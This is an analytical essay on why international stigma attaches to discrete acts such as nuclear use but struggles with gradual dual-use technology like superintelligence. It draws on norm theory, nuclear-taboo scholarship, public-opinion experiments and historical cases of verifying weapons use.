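# Why stigma attaches to rare, discrete acts and struggles with pervasive dual-use technology

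## What is a taboo, and how does stigma restrain anyone?

In international politics, stigma is the discredit that attaches to an act, or to those who commit it, and lowers their standing among their peers. A few acts are so stigmatized that governments treat them as out of bounds, and these are called taboos. The standard example is the use of nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, though nuclear powers have fought several wars that they did not win. Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would like a comparable taboo on attempts to build machines far more capable than any human.

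A nuclear detonation is a single event with a time, a place and usually a known author, and nobody needs an expert committee to establish that it happened. AI capability rises through thousands of ordinary decisions about code, chips, data and staff. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI development by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering. The engineering consists of writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. From outside, the result looks like a gradual rise. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the first months of that period, the record went from 136.6 to 142.7, then to 144.6, then to 147.1. The error margins of the last two scores overlap, so the last increase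 may not be real.

A detonation is a discrete act. It has a date and a doer, and it has clearly either happened or not. The rise of AI is a gradual process made up of many small steps, none of which clearly separates before from after. One hypothesis is that people can stigmatize discrete acts but not gradual processes. There are serious competing hypotheses, and testing this one requires some vocabulary.

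### Norms, taboos and bright lines

Political scientists usually define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). The rule that soldiers spare enemy medics is one example. A norm can exist while people break it, and their excuses are often the best evidence for it. In the 1990s, American officials kept explaining why they had to go on using land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the officials would not have needed to explain this without a growing norm against mines.

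A taboo is stronger because most actors treat the prohibition as beyond ordinary weighing of advantages and disadvantages, as many Hindus treat the ban on eating beef. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, describes taboos as absolute, "unthinking" and taken for granted, and says the taboo lies in people's beliefs about the behaviour, not in the behaviour itself. The distinction matters because eighty years without nuclear war could have causes unrelated to anyone's beliefs about right and wrong.

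A bright line is a boundary so clear that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. "No alcohol before driving" is a bright line, but "do not drive while impaired" isn't, because people can disagree about who is impaired. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) applies the phrase to the threshold between using a nuclear weapon and not using one.

Those who break a norm incur stigma. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of stigma to states. Adler-Nissen divides the process into labelling, stereotyping, the separation of "them" from "us", and loss of status with the discrimination that follows. An international index of perceived corruption labels many governments and even affects who receives aid, but on her account full stigma also requires the loss of status. South Africa under apartheid underwent all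 four parts of the process.

### What a bid for superintelligence would be

Dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, often through the same equipment and skills. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and has also served as a poison gas. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They also observe that AI reaches into virtually every sector, including finance and healthcare; nerve agents have no such range of uses.

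Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. "Far" and "nearly all" are both matters of degree, and measurement does not make the definition precise. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", they write, and assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

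A bid for superintelligence is a deliberate attempt by a state or company to build it, especially ahead of rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. A company that built the same data centres and trained the same models, but talked only about better office software, would be hard to tell apart from Alibaba. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has its parties promise not to develop superintelligence, or seek to develop it, "by any means". This wording is as absolute as any taboo, but it prohibits pursuing a goal rather than committing a specific act. The same article also requires international supervision of AI chips and chip manufacturing, which inspectors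 can find.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful international norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. In the first stage, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs campaign to establish a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, went on to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the protection of medics and the wounded in war is largely a result of his campaign. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from and language that makes a familiar practice look wrong. Sometimes they also have to violate the accepted standards of their day, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay their taxes.

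If the entrepreneurs persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink say that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states matter more than others, as France and Britain did in the campaign against land mines because they produced them. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm largely because other governments have. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. With land mines the cascade took months. Some 60 states supported a ban in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had taken up the treaty by December. The last stage is internalization, when people stop discussing the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote.

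The scheme is better at describing how norms succeed than at predicting which ones will. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot say in advance when they will, and many norms never reach that point. They also note that governments often agree on what counts as a violation only when they write the norm into international rules, so a norm may start out much vaguer than it ends up.

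The campaign against superintelligence is still in the emergence stage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. This coalition is unusually broad, but it is made up of individuals, and reaching the tipping point depends on states.

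### How stigma changes what people do

The most obvious penalty is loss of standing. A government known as a rogue loses trust and credibility, and so misses some bargains it could otherwise strike. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that leaders also want their country to belong and want others to think well of them. The evidence for this comes mostly from individuals. In some experiments, people say things that are plainly false to avoid disagreeing with the group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that findings about individual esteem are difficult to apply to states.

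Pressure also comes from a government's own citizens, who judge it partly by what foreigners say about it. Campaigners with a minority cause at home can strengthen their case by pointing to a norm abroad. Domestic pressure matters most when a norm is new. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. Similar domestic pressure has begun over superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites Future of Life Institute polling in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop it until its makers could show it was safe and controllable. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

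The deepest effect of a taboo is that an option drops out of consideration altogether, so nobody proposes it. Tannenwald thinks this happened to battlefield nuclear strikes that some American officials once found plausible. This effect is also the hardest to prove, because officials would be just as likely to stay silent about an option that had never been much use.

### Accepting the label, denying it or wearing it with pride

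The stigmatized have some choice in how they respond, which Adler-Nissen illustrates with three countries. West German leaders accepted the stigma of Nazism. They sought the approval of the Western states that had condemned their country and joined those states' institutions in the 1950s. From the 1980s, German elites confronted the past with memorials and public argument. Over the decades, other countries came to admire this way of dealing with guilt.

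When Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, the other fourteen members of the European Union froze their bilateral relations with Vienna. At one summit the hosts dropped the usual group photograph because some leaders would not stand beside the Austrian chancellor. The chancellor's government never disputed that European democracies ought to shun Nazism, but it denied that the label fitted and insisted that Austria belonged among those democracies. Smaller member states grew uneasy, and a committee of three reported that the sanctions had strengthened the Freedom Party. The fourteen lifted the sanctions after seven months, with the party still in office.

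Cuba's government responded in a third way, by treating American condemnation as a source of pride. Adler-Nissen argues that this can make the accuser look like the transgressor. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a later thesis on Russia and the West, adds evasion to these responses.

The effect of stigma depends largely on whether the accused shares the norm and on what resources it has. A poor state recovering from civil war can hardly defy international shaming, while very powerful states, Adler-Nissen writes, may feel they can ignore it. That exception is a problem for AI, since those most likely to try to build superintelligence include American and Chinese companies and the governments behind them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's boast that the United States is leading China and everyone else in AI. A leader who boasts of this may take an accusation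 of racing as praise.

OpenAI's leaders have come closer to the Austrian response. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, but these could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows, which makes them a poor candidate for a bright line. On one reading, OpenAI's leaders concede that there is a disgraceful way to build superintelligence but deny that they are building it that way.

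### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that discreteness makes stigma possible. A commenter on the forum essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* makes the point informally, remarking that "doing AI" is a less well-defined category than using human stem cells. A government loses standing when others agree that it has done the forbidden thing. Voters can punish only what they notice, and officials cannot rule out an option that is never presented to them. Finnemore and Sikkink report the view of several scholars that clear and specific norms are more effective than complex ones. In *Global prohibition regimes*, a study of bans on activities such as piracy, slavery and drug trafficking, Nadelmann (1990) argues that success depends not only on commitment and money but also on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement.

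In that form, though, the hypothesis is too hard to disprove. Nearly every gradual process includes some visible, datable step that a norm can forbid, such as licensing a new coal plant, so a defender of the hypothesis could find one in hindsight wherever a campaign succeeded. The hypothesis therefore has to be about steps that outsiders could have identified before the campaign began. Causation may also run the other way. Tannenwald holds that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then maintain it, and the political scientist Richard Price denies that chemical weapons became taboo because they were intrinsically more terrible than others. If campaigners create such lines, then discreteness is partly a product of stigma and cannot fully explain it.

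Discreteness is also not enough by itself. Taking a drink is clearly a discrete act, yet the temperance movement never reached a tipping point, although many of its organizers also worked in the successful campaigns around slavery and women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink account for this with the first rival explanation, visible victims. On the view that Sikkink developed with Margaret Keck, campaigns do best where vulnerable people suffer bodily harm through a short chain of causes. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this may be why norms against smoking gained force once people learned what second-hand smoke did to bystanders. Lighting a cigarette was just as discrete an act before then, so discreteness doesn't explain the change.

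Realists explain world politics by power and interest, so they would expect taboos to follow the interests of the great powers. Petrova's study of the 1997 mine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions challenges the simplest version of this view. She argues that both norms took off despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China, and partly because of it. A realist can reply that a treaty without those three mostly binds states that had less need of the weapons. But that is a different explanation, in which governments condemn things they can do without because of their low military or economic value.

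Something is easier to give up when it has substitutes. Tannenwald counts the build-up of conventional alternatives to nuclear weapons among the signs of the taboo, but it may equally have helped make the taboo bearable. Decision rules could also matter, whatever the act is like. In a forum that works by consensus, one government can block a ban that most of the world wants. The sponsors of the mine treaty negotiated outside such a forum, so the United States could not block it by refusing to join.

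These explanations are very hard to separate in the two cases that prompted the question. Nuclear use is discrete, but it also had horribly visible victims, and the armies that gave it up had other weapons. Superintelligence is the opposite on nearly every count. People approach it by degrees, it could have enormous economic and military value, it has no obvious substitute and no victims yet, and great powers are among those who may want it. If campaigners fail to stigmatize it, the failure will fit every explanation and won't be evidence for discreteness in particular. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are better evidence, especially any widespread and profitable practice that became disgraceful anyway.

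## Why was the use of nuclear weapons easy to single out?

Governments came to treat firing a nuclear weapon as unacceptable while they continued to build, improve and make threats with nuclear weapons. It wasn't obvious beforehand where they would draw the line. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, so a rule against very large explosions would have allowed the use of some nuclear weapons.

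### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). It examines limited war, in which enemies fight hard but hold something back. Each side would prefer some limit to none, since a war without limits could destroy them both. But no court will enforce a limit, and enemies can rarely negotiate one during a war, so each has to infer from the other's behaviour what it will tolerate.

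That makes it a problem of coordination, and people often solve such problems with focal points. A focal point is a solution that people converge on without agreeing on it beforehand, because it stands out to all of them. Two friends who lose each other in a large railway station may both wait under the clock. Schelling proposes an exercise in which everyone in a group separately writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and they win a prize only if they all write the same one. They can restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use or anything else, and they can also choose no limit or no nuclear weapons at all. He predicts that people who write something simple and all-or-nothing will match others in the group, and that the rest will match few or none. He admits that the exercise could not prove which limits would survive a real war.

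Nuclear weapons vary smoothly in size, in how armies deliver them and in what they aim them at. Schelling argues that because there is no natural break anywhere on the scale, the only limit that stands out is zero. Limits of this sort, he writes, have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". An officer might draw the opposite conclusion from the same smooth variation, that a small nuclear weapon is just another piece of artillery and needs no special rule.

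In a later book, *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes, Schelling makes the same point with questions: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" If armies may use the weapons only on troops in the field, how close to a village can the troops be? A general allowed to destroy one uniquely important bridge will soon find a second target that is almost as important. Schelling thinks "no gas" had the same simplicity in the Second World War, when the armies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield.

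On this account, such a line has authority because each side expects the other to respect it. Bows and arrows also kill and maim, but there is no tradition of leaving them unused. The land on one side of a border is much like the land on the other, yet everyone treats an army's crossing as a change in the war. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls how carefully both sides observed such a line in the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids would start from North Korea. Chinese planes coming from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Even a parallel of latitude will serve as a line if nothing better is available. The hope behind compute thresholds, which limit the number of calculations used to train an AI model, is that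 a number will serve too.

Even a very small nuclear strike could therefore do great harm beyond the damage on the ground. It would destroy the expectation that nuclear weapons will not be used, and both sides would have to look for another limit, which might not exist. Schelling thought the main inhibition could disappear with the first use.

This theory of how enemies bargain explains well why the limit settled at zero use, but not why firing a nuclear weapon would be disgraceful as well as dangerous. Drivers who keep to the right have also converged on a focal point, and they don't think people in left-driving countries are immoral.

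### How the line acquired its moral force

About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and most American leaders saw them as a continuation of the bombing they were already doing. Tannenwald notes that the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, while the bomb on Hiroshima immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000. In her account, the new weapon could have been classed with ordinary bombs or with poison gas, which was a normal weapon in the First World War but was not used in the Second. American officials worried enough about the comparison with gas to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

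Tannenwald traces how people moved the bomb into the second category. President Harry Truman, who had ordered its use, refused to give the armed forces custody of it and handed it to a civilian commission, telling officials that "this isn't a military weapon". In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons alongside lethal chemical and biological ones. From 1954, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists and peace groups told the public about it. Researchers had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products by July 1953. People who had thought of the bomb as a very large explosive began to see it as a kind of poison.

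Some of the motives for stigmatizing nuclear weapons were strategic rather than moral. In 1950 about 500 million people signed a communist-led organization's petition to ban the bomb. The Soviet Union was then well behind in nuclear weapons, so it had good reason to make its rival's best weapon look disgraceful. Tannenwald counts this among the causes of the stigma too.

She calls the result a bright-line norm because anyone who crosses the threshold immediately enters a new world, with consequences that nobody can foresee. She accepts that zero was a convenient focal point but denies that focal points are natural, arguing that they depend on culture, politics and the observer. She disagrees with Schelling less than it may seem, because he also wrote that people could strengthen or erode the distinction by how they talked and acted.

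Physics made the use of nuclear weapons easier to single out. A nuclear explosion releases energy by a different process from a chemical one, produces radiation and leaves traces that distant instruments can often detect. But people still had to decide that this clear distinction mattered more than other possible ones, such as the size of the explosion or the number of civilians killed.

American leaders might have decided otherwise. Tannenwald suggests that the taboo might not have developed at all if Dwight Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Schelling gives similar weight to the Korean War, arguing that if American leaders had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, they would have had a strong case for using some in Korea even without any military need.

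### Attempts to blur the line

Eisenhower's administration tried to undo the distinction. In February 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the administration should break down "this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In October the president approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The following year NATO allowed its commanders to plan on using battlefield nuclear weapons promptly, whether or not the enemy had used any, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

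In his Nobel lecture, Schelling reads Eisenhower's comparison of nuclear weapons to bullets as more an exhortation than a policy decision. If the weapons had been like bullets, the president would hardly have needed to say so. By 1957 Dulles was conceding that the world would not accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and that if the United States used them it would be "cast as a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". A year later Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Tannenwald stresses that neither man had come to share the taboo. They thought it was mistaken but still judged that the consequences of breaking it would be too serious, which is good evidence that stigma can restrain people who do not believe in it.

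The line against using nuclear weapons then grew stronger with time. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of nineteen dangerous years without nuclear use, a number that struck Schelling. The years of restraint had become a reason for further restraint, because a leader who used nuclear weapons would destroy a tradition that others had taken risks to build.

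Proposals to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering also threatened the line. In 1960 Schelling had pointed out that anyone who wanted to weaken it could start with "nuclear dynamite", using explosions to move earth in poor countries. Supporters of such "peaceful nuclear explosions" imagined using them to create new river beds in northern Russia, harbours and a bypass canal for the Nile. The American Atomic Energy Commission wanted the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to permit these explosions, but arms controllers in the same government wanted it to cover every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose.

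The United States gave up its programme of peaceful nuclear explosions in 1974. Schelling says the decisive objection was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general. Tannenwald's account is more mixed, and includes doubts about the projects' feasibility and environmental effects. A 1970s scheme to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns may be a better example of Schelling's point. He saw experts dismiss it unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state.

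The neutron bomb was a harder test, because it was supposed to make nuclear war less destructive. It was a small weapon that killed mainly by radiation and did comparatively little damage through blast and heat. In principle, it fitted traditional ideas of just war better than most warheads in the US arsenal. When the government considered building and deploying it in 1977 and 1978, there was an uproar at home and abroad, and President Jimmy Carter did not go ahead. Opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it because it was less terrible, and that larger weapons would follow. People concerned only with the number of deaths could have had the same fear, so the episode doesn't prove that opponents held the line between nuclear and conventional weapons sacred. But they did defend that line against a weapon that on its own might have killed fewer people.

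### Why firing the weapons became taboo and owning them did not

While nuclear use was becoming unthinkable, the number of nuclear weapons climbed to nearly 70,000 in the 1980s. Tannenwald describes moral attitudes and arsenals as moving in opposite directions. The 1968 treaty forbids most states to acquire the weapons but, according to E-International Relations, made an exception for the five original nuclear powers on the understanding that they would work towards disarmament. Nearly all nuclear-armed states are now modernizing their forces, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a critical review of research on nuclear restraint. Since 2022, Vladimir Putin has also used nuclear threats to discourage support for Ukraine. Critics condemn all this, but few expect a government to face consequences nearly as severe as those for a nuclear strike.

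The discreteness hypothesis offers an explanation. A country with 10,000 warheads that builds one more has not crossed any line. Replacing an old missile looks like maintenance, and deterrence is a continuing condition with no particular date. Opponents of the build-up did best when they could target a specific step. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the campaign against the neutron bomb succeeded. In the early 1980s, millions of Europeans marched against NATO's plan to deploy particular missiles. NATO deployed them anyway, but Tannenwald credits the protests of those years with helping to bring Ronald Reagan's administration back to arms control talks.

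One problem for the hypothesis is that "no nuclear weapons" is as simple a rule about owning them as about firing them. A state's first bomb is also about as discrete as anything in this history. The nonproliferation treaty relies on that discreteness when it forbids newcomers to acquire a bomb, yet it tolerates possession by France and China. The physical difference between having a bomb and not having one is the same in every country, so it cannot explain the exception. Individual threats are also discrete, since Eisenhower's remark about bullets and Putin's warnings can each be traced to a speaker and a date.

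State interest better explains why use was singled out rather than possession. A nuclear power loses fairly little by giving up the use of its weapons, provided that its enemies do the same, because unused weapons still deter, whereas giving up the weapons themselves would remove the deterrent. American policy followed that distinction closely. In 1967 the United States joined an agreement on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, its first legal restriction on nuclear use, and in 1978 it promised not to use the weapons against non-nuclear members of the nonproliferation treaty. It still refused to rule out first use in general because it relied on nuclear threats to keep its promises to defend allies. In 2017, 122 states backed a treaty that also bans possession, but the nuclear powers did not join.

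Self-interest explains the taboo on use less well. For its first fifteen years, the taboo went against the declared wishes of the strongest nuclear power. Fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy also cannot explain why the United States held back in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War, Britain in the Falklands, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, because none of those enemies had nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan instead describes a prudent "tradition" of non-use, in which leaders hold back partly to avoid setting a precedent for others. This is close to Schelling's mechanism, and outside observers would find it very hard to distinguish from a taboo. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a taboo and of obligation, not just of risk.

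The timing also weakens the substitutes explanation somewhat. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, began a campaign to build expensive conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would depend less on nuclear ones. The Soviet Union insisted for most of that decade that any war there would be nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. Dulles had given up trying to make nuclear weapons acceptable several years before McNamara's campaign. So at least some of the substitutes came after the inhibition, and governments paid for them partly because of it.

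Most plausibly, state interest largely determined which nuclear activities people could effectively stigmatize. Use was one of them, and its discreteness probably helps explain why the limit was zero rather than some number of kilotons.

### Does the public hold the taboo?

If the taboo is a belief, surveys should detect it. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda and varied how effective nuclear and conventional weapons would be. They found only a weak aversion to the nuclear option, and people's answers depended mostly on whether nuclear weapons would be more effective. This result counts against the view that most Americans hold the taboo.

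In a later and more disturbing experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to recreate something like Truman's choice with a present-day enemy. Their subjects read a mock news story in which Iran broke a nuclear agreement, came under severe sanctions and attacked an American aircraft carrier. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* notes that the attack killed 2,403 Americans in the story, the same number as at Pearl Harbor. The United States could then either invade, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on Iranian civilians.

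Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that 60% of respondents supported the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60% still did when it would kill two million. Psychologists call this kind of indifference to rising death tolls psychic numbing. Support was higher among older people, Republicans and those who approve of the death penalty, according to Stanford News (2017). Fewer people chose the bomb when another version of the story included a diplomatic settlement that would work equally well.

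The finding seems to hold beyond the United States, with qualifications. Follow-up studies by Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill in Britain, France and Israel found support for nuclear strikes when they would be more effective. All else equal, people preferred conventional weapons, and their support fell as civilian deaths rose. When Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and law, they concluded that norms against targeting civilians significantly restrained opinion. Smetana and Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. That result is some of the best survey evidence for a bright line against nuclear use, since respondents could not have been objecting to casualties.

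Stigma depends more on other people's reactions than on one's own. NSC 68, an influential American policy paper from 1950 quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that more people in Western Europe than in the United States would doubt that a nuclear war was just. Schwartz ran experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used the weapon. Writing in Lawfare, Schwartz reports that people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when their own government did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country. However, none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so participants had no nuclear retaliation from the target to fear.

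How far these survey results count against a nuclear taboo depends on whether the taboo is supposed to hold among the public or among officials. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Americans' views can shift with the arguments they encounter in press reports. If a taboo works by keeping an option from being raised, a questionnaire that offers the option also removes much of the taboo's protection. The surveys are strong evidence that the American public would not reliably stop a president who proposed a nuclear strike, but weaker evidence about whether officials would propose one.

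*Nuclear Shibboleths* makes the more basic criticism that researchers have usually contrasted norms with calculation as if each were a single thing, when each contains mechanisms that can have opposing effects. These opposing effects matter in practice when nuclear weapons are small and accurate. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with a force of 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target, while the warhead on a Minuteman III missile has a force of 300 kilotons.

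| What holds leaders back | Likely effect of small, accurate weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | Use becomes more likely, because a smaller strike may provoke a smaller reply |
| Credible threats by the other side | Use becomes less likely, because enemies find the threats easier to believe |
| Taboo on anything nuclear | Little change, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear |
| Duty to spare civilians | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |

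A respondent who chooses the bomb may therefore be following a norm, such as the duty to defend one's own soldiers, rather than ignoring norms altogether. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that researchers should pay more attention to how people fight over which norm applies. Campaigners for the 2017 treaty often call nuclear weapons inhumane and indiscriminate. Supporters of accurate nuclear weapons can use the same language against the campaigners, citing an estimate by Lieber and Press that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield weapons. If enough people accepted that argument, the important distinction would be between precise and imprecise weapons, which is a matter of degree.

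## What must outsiders be able to see before they can condemn?

People can condemn someone for crossing a line only if they find out about it. Most acts that governments have tried to forbid are easier to hide, blame on someone else or explain away than a nuclear strike is.

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that international campaigns do best when they can trace a harm to deliberate acts by identifiable people, and worse when the cause is structural, meaning that the harm comes from the way a whole society works and nobody in particular chose it. On this account, illiteracy is harder to campaign against than torture, even if it ruins more lives in the same country, because it has no culprit comparable to a torturer who acted on purpose.

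Outsiders' ability to condemn an act depends on three conditions. Observability is how reliably they can tell that the act happened, attribution is establishing who committed it, and intent is what the culprit was trying to achieve. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

### Detecting the act

The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces of radioactivity on them. According to Burr (2009), who compiled the declassified records, this was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

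Officials therefore followed up the alert by sending up more aircraft, asking separate laboratories to analyse the samples, checking rainwater the navy had collected in Alaska and Washington, and warning the British, who sampled the air north of Scotland. Weather analysts traced the radioactive air back to an explosion in the last days of August. On 23 September President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

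American intelligence had done much worse at following the work that led up to the test. Three days before Truman's announcement, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. They misjudged the Soviet Union's gradual progress by almost four years, while the air force detected the explosion within a week from thousands of kilometres away. This supports the discreteness hypothesis, though imperfectly, because the analysts had also overlooked good secret reports about Soviet supplies for making uranium metal. Detection didn't disgrace the Soviet government, because no norm against testing existed in 1949.

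A 1996 treaty now bans all nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, runs a worldwide network to detect them. Its facilities measure shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd reports that 307 of the planned 337 facilities are working and that the network can reliably detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

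Instruments can't always establish whether an act took place. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two peaks because the expanding fireball turns opaque for a moment and then transparent again. A panel of scientists working for the CIA thought the signal was consistent with a nuclear explosion, but a White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one.

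The White House panel doubted that the flash was a nuclear test mainly because the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed more than usual at the second peak. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. The Vela satellites had also recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, reply that the readings also diverged during confirmed explosions, though later in the flash, and that most debris would have flown out of the sensors' view. In a companion article, De Geer and Wright (2018) add evidence from radioactive traces and underwater sound. Their case for a nuclear test is fairly strong, but they published it almost forty years after the event, too late for anyone who wanted to condemn the test at the time.

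### A banned programme that nobody could inspect

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections. Around the same time, the Soviet government began a large new programme to make such weapons with genetic engineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposed pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. According to *Book Review: Biosecurity in Putin's Russia*, more than 65,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons between 1928 and 1992. Foreign governments learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

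One very visible clue had come in spring 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The next year, the United States suggested that the laboratory had released the spores, and the Soviet government replied that people had eaten tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes the argument that followed, which lasted more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, examined the American evidence at the CIA's request and doubted it. Naturally occurring anthrax was common in the region, and foreigners could not visit the city. In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible".

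The Soviet explanation was false. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city, and they found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. According to people who had worked in the Soviet programme, maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

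Outsiders knew about the deaths almost from the beginning but couldn't observe the forbidden activity that caused them. The strong norm against biological weapons didn't make up for that. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the norm was still strong in 2025 but that countries were struggling to build effective institutions around it. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, compliance and verification were among the subjects of talks in August 2026, more than half a century after the ban.

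### Finding the culprit

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin within a month. Their mandate let them determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who, and the Syrian and Russian governments blamed the rebels.

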